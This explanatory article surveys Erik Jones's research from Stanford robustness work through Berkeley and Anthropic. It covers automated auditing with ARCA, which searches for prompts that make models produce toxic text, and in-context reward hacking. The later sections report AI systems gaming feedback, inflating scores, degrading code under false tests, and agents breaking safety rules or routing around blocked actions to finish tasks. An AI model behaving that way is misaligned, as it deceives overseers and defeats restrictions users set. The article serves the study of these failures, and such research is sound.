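# Erik Jones, AI safety researcher: from Stanford and Berkeley to Anthropic

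## Stanford: early work on robustness, to 2021

Erik Jones is a machine learning researcher who studies how to find the failures of AI models before their developers release them. At Stanford University he earned two degrees and published his first papers, on models that make errors when someone alters their inputs and models that work poorly for particular groups of people. He then did doctoral research with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, where he turned to searching for failures automatically. After Berkeley he joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The Singapore Conference on AI's page *Erik Jones* (2025) lists him as a researcher at Anthropic in April 2025.

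Jones earned a B.S. in mathematics and an M.S. in computer science at Stanford, according to his profile as a 2022 Future of Life Institute fellow. He wrote his two main Stanford papers with Percy Liang, a computer science professor who has worked on robustness and interpretability, according to Liang's Stanford HAI profile. dblp lists one paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the other at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. Aditi Raghunathan, a co-author of the earlier paper, worked with Jones again during his Berkeley years.

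### Average and worst-case accuracy

Jones's Stanford papers concern classifiers, programs that assign an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung. Most of Jones's later work concerns language models, programs that predict the next piece of text, or token, and so write answers to the text a user supplies, the prompt. Both Stanford papers use BERT, an earlier kind of language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and researchers can train it further on labelled examples until it works as a classifier.

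Classifiers are usually scored by average accuracy, the share of test examples they label correctly. This doesn't show where the errors fall. A classifier with 95% accuracy might make all its mistakes on the same 5% of the population, or it might switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when a single letter changes. An average can also hide opposing effects. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), a medical study that Jones co-authored, found no significant change in the average accuracy of 11 pathologists who used an AI assistant, although correct advice clearly raised their accuracy and wrong advice clearly lowered it.

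Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are altered or unusual. Researchers measure it by accuracy in some worst case rather than on average. To test resistance to tampering, they count an example as correct only if the classifier labels every permitted alteration of it correctly. If they are concerned about unequal treatment, they report accuracy on the group for which the classifier does worst.

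### Robust Encodings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) set out to defend text classifiers against an attacker who adds typos. The attacker may edit each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but must leave the first and last letters in place. People can usually still read the result, such as "thae mvie wis misreable" for "the movie was miserable". The choices multiply from word to word, so that four-word sentence has 431,842,320 variants, and the film reviews in one test set average about 10^97 each.

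Nobody can run a classifier on that many inputs. Some earlier defences trained the model on examples with typos, which prepared it for the typos the researchers happened to generate but gave no guarantee against others that a cleverer attacker might find. Other methods did prove a bound on the damage, but the bounds were too loose to be useful for large networks, and the methods did not work with BERT at all.

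The researchers' solution was to put a fixed encoding step in front of the classifier, which replaces each word with a code shared by many spellings. They took the 100,000 most frequent English words in a large corpus and linked any two that could turn into the same typo. They then grouped linked words into clusters and used the most frequent word in each cluster as its code. A string outside the vocabulary receives the code of the most frequent word that it could be a misspelling of. If it isn't a plausible misspelling of any word in the vocabulary, it receives a general placeholder. The researchers then trained BERT in the ordinary way, with only the codes as input.

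Choosing the clusters means balancing two aims. Stability is high when all the misspellings of a word lead to the same code, or at least to very few codes. Fidelity is high when different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can still tell what a sentence means. One code for the whole language would be perfectly stable and useless, while a separate code for every string would preserve all meaning and stop no attack. The researchers scored stability by the average number of codes an attacker can reach from a word, with frequent words counting for more. Their fidelity score penalises clusters that merge several common words, since a classifier learns to treat a shared code much like its commonest member. A weight γ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

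score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

When γ is 0, only stability counts, and each chain of linked words becomes a single cluster. For the balanced version, the researchers set γ to 0.3, started with each word in its own cluster, and repeatedly merged the pair of clusters that most improved the score until no merger improved it.

The paper illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Suppose a sentence contains "aunt" and an attacker deletes the "n", leaving "aut". A spelling corrector has to guess, because "aut" could equally be "at" with a "u" added. If "at" and "aunt" share a cluster, both "aunt" and "aut" are encoded as "at", so the classifier receives the same input before and after the attack. However, it can then distinguish "aunt" from "at" only by the surrounding words.

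The rare word "abet" is harder to cluster because it shares the typo "aet" with "at" and other typos with "about". Both "at" and "about" are too common to merge without a real loss of meaning. The balanced clustering keeps them apart, even though this lets an attacker who misspells "abet" reach more than one code.

The guarantee comes from checking every code sequence that any permitted combination of typos could produce for a given sentence. A computer can list these sequences, run the classifier on each, and see whether the answer ever changes. If typos can give one word two possible codes and every other word only one, there are two sequences to check, even if the sentence has millions of misspelled versions. With the balanced clusters, 66% of the test sentences in the easiest dataset and 25% in the hardest had only one possible sequence. The researchers counted the attack as successful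 for the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 sequences.

They tested the method on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same (two tasks), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (two tasks), and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They compared it mainly with a typo corrector that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2019, which tries to restore the original words before they are passed to BERT. The figures are average percentage accuracies over the six tasks.

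| System | Unaltered text | Limited search for harmful typos | Every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 | too many to check |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1 | 12.2 | too many to check |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | too many to check |
| Codes with maximum stability, then BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Balanced codes, then BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

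The corrector's 35.3% comes from a search that tried only a handful of typos per word, so a more thorough attacker would probably push it lower, whereas no attacker within the rules can push the balanced codes below 71.3%. On film reviews, the codes scored 80.7% with typos allowed in every word, higher than the 75.0% the corrector had scored in its own, easier test, which allowed only one typo per review.

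On unaltered text, the balanced codes score 10.1 points lower than plain BERT. The loss varies by task, with under four points lost on one of the paraphrase tasks and more than fifteen on the larger of the two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, where small differences in wording presumably matter more. A service that nobody attacks would therefore perform considerably worse with the codes without needing the protection.

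How much meaning the codes lose depends on the attack. Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who can shuffle the inner letters of a word in any order, turning "perturbation" into "peabreuottin". A code made of the word's first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order and its last letter stays the same however the inner letters are shuffled. A limited search for harmful shuffles cut plain BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With the codes, accuracy was 81.4% with or without shuffling.

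### Selective classification

The second paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), is about classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes some threshold and otherwise abstain. In a hospital, abstaining might mean handing the case to a doctor. Confident predictions tend to be right more often, so abstaining should raise accuracy on the remaining cases. Jones and his colleagues found that it does so on average, but that some groups can fare worse as a result.

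In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets 810 of 900 people right in a large group and 40 of 100 right in a small one, for an overall accuracy of 85%. It is then allowed to abstain when it is unsure. In the large group it answers 620 cases and gets 600 right, and in the small group it answers 40 and gets 10 right. Overall accuracy rises to about 92%, but accuracy in the small group falls from 40% to 25%, because the classifier tended to be more confident there when it was wrong than when it was right.

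Such confident mistakes arise when a model relies on a cue that usually, but not always, accompanies the right label. The researchers used five datasets in which earlier work had found such a cue, and they grouped the examples by combination of label and cue.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Group that usually fares worst | Worst group's accuracy as abstentions rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
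| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Patients with fluid and no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic comments with such a mention | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Neutral pairs with negation words | Rises slowly |

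Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The X-ray case is the most worrying, because patients with fluid but no chest tube include those who haven't yet been diagnosed or treated. On MultiNLI, abstaining helped every group but still widened the gap. When the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Results were similar with a second measure of confidence, which reruns the model with parts of the network switched off at random and measures how much its answers vary.

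To explain the pattern, the paper works with the margin of a prediction. This is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus that confidence if its answer is wrong. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(t) is the share of margins below t, accuracy on what remains is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

or the surviving right answers divided by all surviving answers. Raising the threshold a little improves accuracy when it strips out a larger fraction of the surviving wrong answers than of the surviving right ones.

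Jones and colleagues proved when this happens for symmetric distributions of margins. Their condition, which they call left-log-concavity, is that the logarithm of F must be concave (it never curves upwards) everywhere to the left of the mean. Bell curves satisfy it, as do equal mixtures of two bell curves of the same width. Under this condition, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% without abstentions, and falls steadily if it is below 50%. When a bell curve is centred below zero, the right answers all lie in one thinning tail, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of them than of the wrong answers. On CelebA the classifier is right about most people but wrong about most blond men, so raising the threshold increases accuracy overall but lowers it for blond men.

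The theorem does not explain the results on two of the five datasets, Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. There, the worst group's accuracy starts above 50%, but its margins lean towards confident errors, and accuracy first rises and then falls. Jones and his co-authors left this behaviour as an open question. For a broader result on gaps between groups, they compared each selective classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. The paper proves that a selective classifier can never beat the reference, at any threshold, when the worst group's margins have the same log-concave distribution as everyone else's but shifted lower.

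These results suggest reducing the accuracy gap between groups before letting a model abstain. The researchers retrained their models with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the error on whichever group currently has the highest error, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error. Before abstaining, the retrained models had much more similar accuracies across groups. Abstaining then improved accuracy on the worst group on every dataset, at about the same rate as the reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The groups' margin distributions also became more similar. This was partly luck, because group DRO does not aim for similar distributions and equal starting accuracy does not ensure them. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) later presented both the finding and this remedy.

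### What the tester has to know beforehand

Group DRO requires a label for each training example's group, and the researchers warned that such labels are not always available. The typo defence has a similar requirement, because its guarantee covers only one family of edits, specified before the codes were built. The sentence "th movie as miserable" falls outside that family, since "the" has lost its last letter and "was" its first. The researchers suggested that the method could extend to synonyms, which can also be listed, but expected more trouble with inserted sentences or rearranged syntax. In both papers, the tester must therefore name the groups or perturbations in advance, and neither paper offers a way to find ones that nobody has thought of.

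## Berkeley: searching for failures automatically, 2021 to 2023

At Berkeley, Jones turned to finding failures that testers had not listed beforehand. His adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and is chief executive of the research lab Transluce, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025).

In 2022 Jones received the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, which supports research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A panel of 25 academics chose the first eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications (Will Jones, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, 2022). The fellowship funds five years of doctoral study, with up to $40,000 a year for tuition, fees and stipend and another $10,000 for research expenses. Erik Jones studied the robustness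 of "forthcoming" machine learning systems and, according to his Future of Life Institute profile, aimed to make them more predictable, more reliable and better aligned with human preferences.

### Borrowing hypotheses from psychology

A language model that writes code can produce endless different wrong programs, whereas a classifier can go wrong in only as many ways as it has labels. Some wrong programs simply fail to run, but others do far more damage, such as deleting everything in the user's home directory. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) therefore looked for kinds of error that recur across many prompts, even when the wrong programs look different.

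Jones and Steinhardt used cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which people depart from rational judgement, to decide which errors to test for. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had revealed many of these biases by asking people carefully designed questions, without knowing what went on in their brains, and Jones and Steinhardt studied models in the same way. They picked a bias, guessed what the matching error would be in a code-writing model, and altered ordinary prompts to provoke it. They then checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong answers showed the predicted error. They mainly tested OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, with some further tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.

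One experiment was based on the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same decision is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. A code model might likewise rely on irrelevant text in its prompt. Jones and Steinhardt took 164 short programming problems from a standard benchmark and placed an unrelated function above each one, whose body was a single useless line such as a command to print "Hello world!". Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only 2.4% to 10.6% with the extra function, depending on the line. It copied the useless line into 81% of its answers, compared with 4.5% when the prompt did not contain it.

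Another experiment draws on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Programmers often square numbers and then add them, but they seldom add first and then square. The experiment tested Codex on only twelve combinations of operations. Codex wrote six correct programs (50%) when prompts asked for the usual order and two (17%) when they asked for the reverse. When the reversal caused an error, it mostly wrote the usual version instead.

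The most serious errors came from a test based on attribute substitution, people's tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. The researchers asked Codex to write code that deletes only files that use all the software packages named in the prompt. The code was correct for 90% of prompts that named one or two packages, but for at least 80% of prompts that named three or more, it wrongly deleted files because it checked for any one of the packages or only the first.

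These errors resemble human ones but may have different causes. Jones and Steinhardt suggested that programmers may often leave a function unfinished when the one before it is unfinished too. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation would then copy the useless line because its training data contain that pattern.

Some of the specific errors have disappeared in later models. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites research in which GPT-3 made intuitive mistakes on psychological tests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided. The general approach has held up better. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 newer models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them.

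### Auditing as a search

Researchers who use human biases as a guide can only find model errors that resemble human ones. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledged this and called for methods without that limit. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) introduced one, which searches a finished model for unwanted behaviour before its release. Jones wrote the paper with Steinhardt, Anca Dragan, also at Berkeley, and Aditi Raghunathan, who had worked with him on the typo defence at Stanford and had since moved to Carnegie Mellon University. The method could try any sequence of tokens of a chosen length, not only misspellings.

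The tester first writes an auditing objective, φ(x, o), which gives a high score to a prompt x and output o that show the behaviour sought. To find French prompts that a model continues in English, the tester defines φ as the sum of two scores, one for how French the prompt is and one for how English the output is. To find prompts that lead to a particular name, the tester sets φ to 1 if the output is that name and 0 otherwise.

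A high score is worthless unless the model really does answer x with o. In these experiments the model always chose the most probable next token, and this rule gives a search little guidance, since a small change to the prompt usually leaves the chosen token as it was and then suddenly switches it. Jones and colleagues therefore rewarded pairs in which the output was probable, and searched for the pair that maximises

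φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the output o given the prompt x, and λ sets its weight relative to the auditing objective. If this probability is above one half, the model is certain to produce o, because every token in o must then also have a probability above one half, and no other token can be more likely. In practice, the model often produced o at much lower probabilities. The search stops when the model produces o and φ is high enough, or when the search runs out of attempts.

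The search varies both the prompt and the output. This is more complicated than varying only the prompt and scoring the resulting output, but it can move the output directly towards the target behaviour, which helps when that behaviour is rare.

### Choosing each token

The researchers called their search method ARCA, short for autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent. It starts with random tokens in both the prompt and the output. It then goes through the positions one at a time, replacing each token with the best alternative it can find while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds.

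GPT-2, one of the models audited with ARCA, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Running the model once for each token at every position would take far too long, so ARCA ranks all the tokens with a quick estimate and computes the exact score only for the top 32.

Earlier methods based this estimate on a gradient. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient shows how the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by every token's embedding gives a rough ranking of the whole vocabulary in one step. This linear approximation becomes less accurate for tokens whose embeddings are far from the point where the gradient was taken.

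For output tokens, the gradient also omits how likely the model was to produce the token. It measures only how the token affects the model's later predictions. Suppose the prompt is "Florida governor", the output so far is "Rick", and the search has to choose one last token. Nothing follows that token, so the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero and gives the search no reason to prefer "Scott" to "banana".

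ARCA avoids this by splitting the log probability. If token v goes in position i of an output with n tokens, then

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first term is the probability of everything up to and including v. A language model computes probabilities for all possible next tokens, so a single run gives the exact value of this term for the whole vocabulary, and "Scott" now ranks far above "banana". The second term covers the tokens after v. ARCA estimates this term and φ together by linear approximation, averaging the gradients at 32 random tokens so that the estimate depends less on any one starting point. Positions in the prompt have no exact term, because the objective does not include the probability of the prompt.

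### What the search found

Jones and colleagues audited a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Both were far smaller than the leading models of 2023. The team compared ARCA with two existing methods. AutoPrompt also uses gradients to shortlist tokens, but it uses only the gradient at the current token and has no exact term. GBDA replaces the choice of tokens with adjustable probabilities and optimises them.

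In the first experiments, the researchers fixed the output and searched only for a prompt, which could not share any tokens with the output. The outputs were short toxic comments from news sites and the names of the 100 US senators in October 2022. Some outputs may be impossible to obtain with any prompt, so for the toxic comments they also calculated a normalised success rate, which excludes outputs that no method produced.

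| Task | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic outputs from GPT-2, normalised | 58 | 29 | 4 |
| Senators' names from GPT-2, any prompt | 72 | 58 | 5 or less |
| Senators' names from GPT-2, lowercase prompts only | 55 | 30 | 5 or less |
| Senators' names from GPT-J, any prompt | 58 | 50 | 5 or less |

Without normalisation, every method succeeded less than half the time on the three-token outputs. ARCA's lead in these tests comes from averaging the gradients, since the exact term makes no difference when the output is fixed.

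The prompts also exposed mistakes in what the models had learned. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who had left that office in 2019, and "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas.

The exact term mattered once the search had to find the output as well as the prompt. When the researchers looked for harmless prompts with toxic completions, ARCA reliably found examples in both models, while AutoPrompt never found one. They first used a neural network to score toxicity, but the search returned text that the network scored as toxic when it wasn't. They switched to a simpler score that rates each token separately and adds up the results. This is harder to exploit, but it can miss an insult made entirely of harmless words.

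The language experiments show a similar weakness. ARCA again found French prompts with English completions where AutoPrompt found none, but one of ARCA's prompts was "estchef tenant", which GPT-2 continued with "in the city". "Chef" and "tenant" are also English words, so the switch to English is less surprising than the score suggests.

ARCA needs gradients, so it could not run on GPT-3, which outsiders could use only by sending it prompts. The researchers instead took 100 prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic text and tried them on GPT-3. Half of GPT-3's answers began with the same token as GPT-2's, 4% matched exactly, and about 20% were toxic. Prompts found on a small open model could therefore reveal some failures of a larger closed one.

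### Auditing, filtering and the limits of search

Jones and colleagues gave several reasons to audit a model before release, even though a developer who can score bad behaviour could instead use the score to filter out bad outputs after release. Filters also block harmless text, sometimes more often for particular groups of people, whereas a false alarm in an audit only takes someone's time to check. A model that gives instructions to a moving car can't simply withhold the next one. Filtering can also slow down every answer.

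Their last reason is that a score can be useful in an audit even if it misses some cases of a failure. A filter lets through any bad output that scores too low, but an audit can expose the same failure through a few high-scoring examples, and the developer can then repair the model. This assumes that a repair based on those examples will also fix the cases the search missed, which the experiments did not test. A developer who doubts the repair could also keep a filter.

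The researchers presented ARCA as an addition to existing tools and said that no existing method could reliably find all of a model's failures on its own. ARCA's prompts were often gibberish that no ordinary user would type. Adding a term that favours fluent text and fixing the opening words, such as a celebrity's name, made the prompts more natural, but they still didn't read like normal text. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the model lacks the failure. Jones later criticised this kind of optimisation in his work at Anthropic on rare failures.

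Later researchers have dealt with some of these limits. In *CALM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed no access to the target model's internals. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write prompts, rewarding it when the target's answer met one of two objectives from the 2023 paper. They added a bonus for unusual tokens to keep it exploring before it had any success. On the toxicity task, it scored over 80% against Meta's Llama-3-8B after about 15,000 queries. They detected toxicity with a list of words, because they too considered neural classifiers easy to fool. The prompts could still be odd. One that led to a senator's name already contained his surname, which Jones and colleagues' rule against shared tokens would have excluded.

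To find more natural prompts, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Liang and Steinhardt, trained a language model as an investigator in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025). They collected a target model's answers to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. They then reinforced prompts that made a desired answer more probable, and penalised strategies the investigator had already used so that it would try others. The training requires the probabilities that the target assigns to text, but not its gradients.

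Li and colleagues could also describe the behaviour they wanted in a sentence and use a language model to judge whether an answer fitted. To elicit the myth that red angers bulls, for example, the investigator's prompt was a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the animal. With 25 attempts at each behaviour, the investigator elicited 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of behaviours based on descriptions of mental disorders. But the judge was the same model as the one being tested, Llama-3.1 8B, and Jones's experience with toxicity classifiers is a reason to treat such scores with some caution.

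Others have searched automatically for prompts that make chat models give harmful answers they should refuse to give. Li and colleagues note that people often cannot interpret these prompts. More recent auditors can use several techniques. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates models with hidden behaviours. It can write the opening of a model's answer to see how the model continues, and some versions of the agent can also read the model's internal activity. None of these methods can certify that a model is free of a given failure.

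### Failures described in words

ARCA and its successors need someone to specify which behaviour to look for. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) removed much of that requirement for systems that make images, videos or 3D scenes from text. Shengbang Tong and Jones contributed equally. Their system, MultiMon, relies on the fact that if two sentences mean different things but produce the same picture, the picture must be wrong for at least one of them.

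Many image generators first pass the text through CLIP, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. If CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly identical embeddings, the generator is unlikely to distinguish them. MultiMon can therefore find likely failures by comparing embeddings, without generating any images.

It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and uses a second text model to discard pairs with similar meanings. It then gives GPT-4 the 150 remaining pairs that CLIP treats as most alike and asks what general mistakes they share. GPT-4 describes each type of mistake, such as a failure to register negation, and writes new pairs to test it. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Steinhardt suggests similarly using language models to read an AI system's conversations and pick out patterns that should not be there.

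MultiMon found 14 such systematic failures, including confusion about numbers, positions and words like "few" and "many". For 12 of them, at least half of GPT-4's new pairs also had very similar CLIP embeddings. Without the example pairs, GPT-4 named only 2 of the 14, so most of the failures came from the examples rather than from its prior knowledge of such models.

To see whether the pictures were wrong too, two of the researchers labelled images from Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of the pairs GPT-4 produced when it started from random pairs. Many of the failures also appeared in systems that did not use CLIP. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which has its own text encoder, made errors on about 69% of the 27 prompts that the researchers had published before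 its release.

The failures the method finds still depend on the sentences it starts with. One collection revealed confusion about time but not about numbers, and another did the reverse. The method also can't detect the error when a system produces two different wrong pictures for two different sentences.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt argued that testing methods should improve as AI models do and should not depend on human ingenuity, since people may eventually be unable to foresee or even recognise some failures. MultiMon gave some support for the first point, finding 8 systematic failures when it used GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 and 11 when it used an early version of Claude.

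## Berkeley: failures that appear when models are used, 2023 to 2025

ARCA, the search method from 2023, examined one prompt and one output at a time. Jones also studied what goes wrong when people use models for tasks such as summarising documents, revising text in response to feedback, or following loosely worded instructions. Some of these failures are hard to measure on realistic tasks, and others appear only after several rounds of use.

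### Reducing invented details

Language models often hallucinate, or make up details, even when the prompt contains all the information they need. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023), Jones, Palangi and colleagues tried to reduce this. Jones did the work at Microsoft Research, where most of his co-authors were based. dblp also lists him as a co-author of *Orca 2*, a 2023 paper on teaching small models to reason.

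Checking every detail in a long summary is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained models on an artificial task in which a computer can immediately detect made-up information. They gave a model a list of random names and asked, for instance, for the first five people whose first name starts with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination. The two models they used, Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion parameters, got the answer exactly right less than 1% of the time.

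The most successful version tuned the system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before every prompt, without changing the models' parameters. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so the researchers added a sequence of adjustable embeddings to the message and tuned those. They also penalised changes in the model's answers to ordinary reading questions, to stop it from learning accidental features of the name task. For example, correct answers to that task never contain a line break, so a model might learn to avoid line breaks everywhere.

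The researchers then used the tuned message on three realistic tasks: answering search queries from web passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained unsupported information. On average, the hallucination rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3% for Orca, but only from 35.9% to 33.4% for Vicuna. Retraining all of Orca's parameters on the same data raised its rate to 31.5%, even though full retraining worked better on the name lists.

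Orca improved most on clinical reports, where its hallucination rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. Writing less does not fully explain the drop, because the number of terms with no basis in the conversation fell by 19.2%, while the number with a basis in it fell by only 1.4%. Jones and colleagues did not know which properties of an artificial task make the improvement carry over to real ones. They had first tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or interleave two sentences, but the resulting errors did not look like hallucinations.

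### Reward hacking without training

Developers often train models with a reward, a score that is meant to be high for good answers. The score is only an approximation of what they want, and a model can learn to exploit the difference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write this difference as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where r* is the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and r̃ is the score. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that raise r̃ but lower r*. If graders tend to prefer long answers, for example, the model may learn to pad. Jones had met a related problem when his prompt search found harmless text that fooled a toxicity classifier.

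*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) concerns a version of this problem that arises after training. Alexander Pan is the first author, followed by Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Steinhardt. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model uses repeated feedback to pursue a stated goal and causes harmful side effects in the process. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its context, the text it works from, grows to include its earlier attempts and their results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly separates reward hacking during training from reward hacking during inference, when the model is in use.

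A single prompt and answer contain no feedback, so a developer could check thousands of prompts separately, find nothing wrong, and still release a model that behaves badly after several rounds of revision. Pan, Jones and their co-authors distinguished two ways this can happen. The model may keep improving an output, or it may change its plan after an error.

### Improving an output over several rounds

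Suppose a company asks a model to write social media posts that get more engagement. The model writes a post, and both the post and the audience's reaction go into the context for the next attempt. If provocative posts get more responses, the revisions may become more toxic as well as more popular, even though nobody asked for insults. The 2024 experiment found this pattern in tweets, with simulated people as the audience.

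That summary of the result comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), by a separate group led by Jane Pan. They point out that toxicity is a side effect that the engagement goal leaves out. In the usual sense of reward hacking, the score and the true quality diverge on the same goal. The group tested whether this divergence could also happen without training.

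Their experiment used 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 acted as a judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, the judge's scores were much higher than those of human graders who used the same scoring guide. The human scores fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

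Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores similar to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as a grader. When the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, which suggested that stronger models might have less of this problem.

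Newer models still have this problem when they write code. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 184 programming problems. In each problem, they swapped the expected answers of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. Over the rounds, all six models became less accurate on hidden tests that were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving when the researchers left the tests unaltered.

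The models rarely wrote the false answers directly into their programs. For most models, 40% to 70% of the errors came from programs that violated the original problem statement or solved a different problem. These errors are harder to notice than an obvious shortcut.

Training can make models more prone to this. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write code over several rounds, and the number of such errors rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with false feedback to the training, the number fell to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to act on feedback.

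In the coding experiments, the tests gave false information, which a programmer could fix by correcting the tests. The tweets raise a different problem, because an engagement count can be accurate and still leave out the harm. More accurate counts would not make the posts less toxic.

### Simulated and real audiences

The tweet result also depends on how closely simulated people resemble real ones. A simulated audience might respond to provocation more or less than real people do. El and Zou (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Moloch's Bargain*, although they retrained their models and so did not study in-context reward hacking. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate audience members with 20 different personas, and trained two small models to write messages that this audience preferred.

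On the social media task, the audience preferred the trained Qwen model's posts to the original model's in about 57.5% of comparisons, and the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The audience also preferred the trained Llama model's posts to the original's, in about 52.4% of comparisons, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

El and Zou tested only their sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience had chosen it about 55.9% of the time. This suggests that simulated audiences can predict some human preferences, but choosing a product description is very different from reacting to an inflammatory post.

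Real feedback can also have fairly harmless effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to produce messages that users would mark with a "Love" reaction. Users had often given this reaction to messages like "bye, sending love!", and the version trained most strongly to earn it used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%. None of these results shows how toxic a model's posts would become if it revised them for real people without retraining.

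### Changing the plan after an error

The second route concerns agents, language models that can take actions such as running programs or making purchases. Suppose the system blocks an agent's payment. The agent could report the problem, or it could use the error message as feedback and look for another way to finish the task. Its new plan may get around a restriction that the user wanted it to respect. A test that ends before the error would show only the harmless first plan.

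*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied agents in a similar position. In one example, the rules forbid flights, but the user can only arrive on time by flying. No acceptable plan exists, so the agent should refuse and explain why. Jiang and Tang found that agents under this kind of pressure broke safety rules to complete their tasks. Stronger reasoning made the problem worse, because the models used it to justify breaking the rules.

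They also tested travel-planning agents without setting up such a conflict. The agents satisfied fewer of their constraints when the task ran past 50 steps or when occasional tool errors were added. This is weaker evidence that agents break rules to get results, since an agent that exceeds a budget after 50 steps may have lost track of it.

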